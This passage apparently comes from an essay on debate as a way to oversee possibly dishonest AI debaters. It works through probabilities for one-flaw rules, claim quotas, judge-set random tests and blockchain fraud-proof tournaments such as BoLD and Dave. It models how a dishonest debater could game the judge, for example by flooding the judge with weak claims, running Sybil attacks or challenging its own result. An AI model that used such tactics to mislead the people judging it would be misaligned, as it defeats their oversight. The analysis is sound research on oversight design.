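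In an ordinary debate, commitment hurts an honest debater who discovers its own mistake. In the holiday example, if Alice recommends Alaska, Bob recommends Bali, and Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii, she loses even if Hawaii is the best of the three. Losing gives her a reason to name Hawaii at the start next time, which is useful in training, but someone using the debate to choose a holiday would miss the best answer.

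### When one refuted claim loses the debate

A debater that has committed to an answer can still support it with fifty weak claims. The one-flaw rule is meant to stop this by giving the opponent the win if it refutes any one of them.

Suppose 2% of an honest debater's claims are wrong, and 30% of a dishonest debater's. The second figure is about what Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible. Errors are independent, and each side finds all of the other's. If exactly one side has made an error, it loses, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. If *h* is the chance that the honest argument has no errors and *d* the chance that the dishonest one has none, the honest side wins with probability

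1/2 + (*h* − *d*)/2.

| Claims by each side | Honest argument has no errors | Dishonest argument has no errors | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| 5 | 90% | 17% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | Almost 0% | 68% |

The rule works against making many weak claims, because a dishonest debater that makes 50 of them is almost certain to get caught. If the honest side replies with only five claims, it wins 95% of the time. But 64% of honest arguments with 50 claims also contain an error, so an honest debater can't safely argue at that length. In this example, the rule works best with about ten claims on each side.

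If debaters could choose how many claims to make, however, each side would prefer to make one rather than ten, because every extra claim adds risk. The honest side would then win only 64% of the time. Designers would therefore need to combine the rule with a quota requiring both sides to make the same number of claims.

Letting debaters withdraw claims would make longer arguments safer. Unlimited withdrawals would again let a dishonest debater flood its opponent with 50 claims, withdraw each one the opponent refuted, and keep the ones the opponent had no time to reach. But two withdrawals are enough in this example. An honest argument with 50 claims rarely contains more than two errors, so it survives 92% of the time. A dishonest one contains about 15 and survives less than once in 100,000 debates. Withdrawing a claim must also remove everything that depends on it, or a debater could withdraw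 the false step in a proof and keep the conclusion.

Irving and colleagues suggest another remedy for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Debaters state how confident they are in each point, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it was overconfident. One false claim is then only weak evidence of overconfidence, so the judge has to look at many claims. Suppose a debater gives each of 20 claims a 90% chance of being true. If those estimates are accurate, about two claims should be false, and six or more would be false only about 1% of the time. The researchers caution that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

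Critics can abuse the one-flaw rule too. If the judge wrongly upholds 2% of baseless objections, a critic who objects to all 50 claims in a flawless argument has a 64% chance of winning. Cross-examination reduces this to 2% by making the critic choose one objection to decide the debate.

### Letting the judge set an arbitrary test

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) combines a quota with the one-flaw rule and lets the judge add a test. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or hurt economies. Two economists with opposite aims each submit four historical cases. The politician checks all eight, and an economist loses immediately if any of their cases doesn't support their side.

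Suppose 32 of 40 relevant cases support one side and eight support the other. Both economists can easily find four, so the submissions alone don't show who has more. But if the politician announces a preference unrelated to wages, such as for countries with seven-letter names, the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have four that qualify.

A random ranking makes this precise. Before the economists choose, the politician ranks every possible submission from either side, and the higher-ranked one wins. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets of four, and the economist with eight can form only 70. The highest-ranked set is equally likely to be any of these, so the wrong economist wins with probability

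70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2%.

The figure would be 20% with a quota of one case each and 5% with a quota of two. A larger quota magnifies the difference between the two sides, although the politician never has to check more than eight cases.

The politician can do even better if the economists know each other's cases. The politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of the sets of cases that an economist could submit. The economist with 32 cases then has about 162 highlighted sets to choose from on average, and the other usually has none. A highlighted set beats an ordinary one, and the politician uses a random table published in advance to decide between two highlighted sets. If the other economist does have a highlighted set, the economist with 32 cases can almost always find one that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of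 the time.

That accuracy requires the economists to know what evidence the other side has. When they don't, there are debates in which every rule has an error rate of at least *n*/2*m*, where *m* is the number of submissions available to the right side and *n* the number available to the wrong side. Designing a perfect rule is also hard. Even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

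Honest mistakes could easily matter more than these error rates. An economist who misreads 2% of cases has an 8% chance of submitting at least one bad case among four and losing immediately. The method also works less well when the evidence is more evenly divided. With 22 cases against 18, a random ranking would pick the wrong economist 29% of the time.

The biggest problem when budgets are unequal is that the test measures only the evidence each side has found. The model assumes that both economists know all their own cases. Suppose the wrong economist finds all eight of their cases, but the right one has the budget to find only six of 32. The right economist can then form 15 sets to the wrong one's 70, and loses 82% of the time.

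Judges can also ask ordinary questions, such as what supports a particular claim. This makes prepared padding less useful, but the judge has to know which claims to ask about. In the experiment with fictional countries, judges who could check a few statements did worse than those who could check none. An arbitrary test avoids this problem because the judge doesn't need to know where either case is weak.

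### Disputes on blockchains

Engineers have built dispute systems for settings where the liar may be far richer than anyone who objects. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared ledger that thousands of computers copy and check. Having them all repeat every computation would be expensive, so services called optimistic rollups process transactions elsewhere and post only the results. A result becomes final after about a week if nobody disputes it. An attacker who got a false result accepted could steal the money held in the rollup.

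The dispute works like the bisection debate described earlier. The blockchain checks the one step that remains and rejects the party that got it wrong. Each party has a clock, as in chess, and loses if it runs out of time, so an attacker can't win by stalling.

An attacker can instead create thousands of accounts and post a different false result from each. Engineers call this a Sybil attack. If an honest party fights the accounts one at a time, the dispute could last for years. If it fights them all at once, it could run out of money or computing power. Honest parties normally get their costs back after winning, but they need enough money to last until then.

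In a knockout tournament, false accounts would eliminate each other, but an attacker could also eliminate the correct result by posting it from one account and losing on purpose. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) by making every party first commit to its whole computation. Each party posts a fingerprint, a short code that would be different if any intermediate state were different. Whatever the party reveals later has to match the fingerprint, so nobody can misrepresent a correct computation. If an account stops defending the correct claim, any honest party can take over without having to trust whoever posted it.

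The honest side then plays one match per round, and doubling the number of false claims adds only one round, so its effort grows with the logarithm of the number of dishonest parties. Nehab and Teixeira tested this with a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households in about 10 billion instructions. One honest machine defeated 300 dishonest ones in nine rounds, which took 128 minutes with all the machines running on a single server.

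### Paying in money or in time

Rounds take much longer on a real blockchain. An attacker might be able to block honest messages for up to a week, so the clocks have to allow for that delay. In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) calculate that a tournament with only eight false claims could last five weeks. A version with two levels of detail, which reduces the work by recording fewer intermediate states at first, could take 16 weeks.

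BoLD, the protocol designed by Alvarez and colleagues, runs disputes in parallel and finishes within two challenge periods, or about two weeks, however many false claims the attacker posts. The trade-off is that in the version designed for practical use, the honest side's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's. Everyone who posts a claim must also pay a deposit, which liars lose and honest parties get back. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can make an attacker spend ten times as much as the honest side.

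Arbitrum, the rollup BoLD was designed for, recommends a ratio for its main network at which an attacker would spend $6.46 for every $1 spent on defence. Posting a claim requires a deposit of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and challenges require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. Raising the ratio to 1,000 to one would require a deposit of a million ether, worth more than $2.5 billion in late 2024. Honest parties can pool their money, but deposits meant to stop rich attackers still make it difficult for one person to object. BoLD has been running on the main network since February 2025, according to Arbitrum.

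*Dave* (Nehab, de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) returns to something closer to a tournament, sorting claims into small groups for short rounds. Under the recommended settings, the protocol eliminates a claim only after it has failed to win its group 21 times, which is more failures than an attacker could cause by blocking messages. The dispute therefore has to allow one week for blocking in total, instead of one week in every round. Both the delay and the honest side's costs grow with the logarithm of what the attacker spends.

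The table gives *Dave*'s estimates for an attack costing three million ether. Single-level protocols record every step from the start, while three-level BoLD begins with a coarse record and adds detail where the parties disagree.

| Protocol | Honest deposit (ether) | Other honest costs (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Single-level tournament | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| Single-level BoLD | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
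| Three-level BoLD | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

In Dave, the honest side can defeat an attacker with 300,000 times as much money, but the money in the rollup stays locked up for longer. The lockup lasts five weeks, or about seven if the attacker blocks as many messages as it can.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, shows how the choice of deposit affects single-level BoLD. Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the deposit and *P* the cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can post *T*/*B* false claims, so the honest side needs up to

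(*T*/*B*)*P* + *B*.

The total the honest side needs is lowest when the deposit *B* is √(*TP*), which makes the total 2√(*TP*). If the attacker's budget *T* is three million ether and the cost per claim *P* is 1.3 ether, the best deposit is about 2,000 ether, and the honest side needs about 4,000. A deposit of 3 ether would let the attacker post a million claims and raise the honest side's cost to 1.3 million. A deposit of 100,000 would limit the attacker to 30 claims, but hardly anyone else could afford to take part.

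Shoup, who helped design BoLD, argues that Dave makes delay too cheap. Someone could deposit 3 ether, make a single false claim, and delay withdrawals by 1.75 days without blocking any messages. If people were trying to withdraw a million ether at the time, they would lose about 200 ether in interest. He later estimated the loss at only about 1.4 ether for ordinary withdrawals. The deposit therefore seems adequate in normal conditions but too low during a panic.

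He also says that an honest side facing too many opponents could stop arguing and publish a cryptographic proof that the entire result is correct, at an estimated cost of 0.8 ether. This would be cheaper than fighting ten or more false claims individually, and the honest side would never need more than about 1.8 ether. Producing such a proof every hour could cost $14 million a year, so the honest side would produce one only during a large dispute.

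These defences work only if honest people have a reason to take part and can get their messages through. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that when only one challenger receives a reward, a cheat can challenge its own false result from another account, collect the reward and leave the honest challengers to cover their own costs. Sharing the reward among all successful challengers can solve this, as long as the cheat's deposit is large enough.

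For example, suppose the deposit is 1,000 and 20 challengers each spend 10, so at least 20% of the deposit must go to them. If the cheat controls 40% of the challengers and the designers want it to lose at least 70% of its deposit, they can pay out at most 75% of the deposit and must destroy the rest.

The honest side also needs money to start with. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) describes a tournament in which the honest side reuses the money it wins from defeated opponents, so it needs the same starting capital however many challengers appear. Attackers can also spend money to keep the honest side's messages off the blockchain. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that resisting an attacker with $10 billion would take at least $12 million.

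### Why the last step has to be exact

These systems can protect a poor honest party because everyone agrees on the program and the starting point. The same inputs produce the same sequence of steps, so an honest party can find the first false step by comparing its record with the attacker's, as in the bisection debate. The referee can then settle the dispute with certainty, either by running that step or by checking a cryptographic proof of it.

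Questions that need human judgment rarely have such a program. Two honest experts reviewing the same study would probably write different sequences of steps, so a difference between their records wouldn't show that either was lying. The honest side would also have to write out its whole argument before posting a fingerprint, which isn't feasible for the longest arguments.

Even a small error rate in judging the last step can undo the guarantee. Suppose a human judge gets it wrong 1% of the time, independently in each dispute. An honest party that has to defeat 1,000 false claims separately would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. A knockout tournament is slower, but the honest party would play only ten matches and win them all 90% of the time. With a million false claims, it would play 20 matches and win them all 82% of the time.

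Dave's practice of allowing repeated failures could help further if the judge's mistakes were random, but not against a lie that fools the judge every time. If 1% of lies are like this, an attacker who enters a million different lies will have about 10,000 that work, and the honest claim will almost certainly meet one of them before the end.
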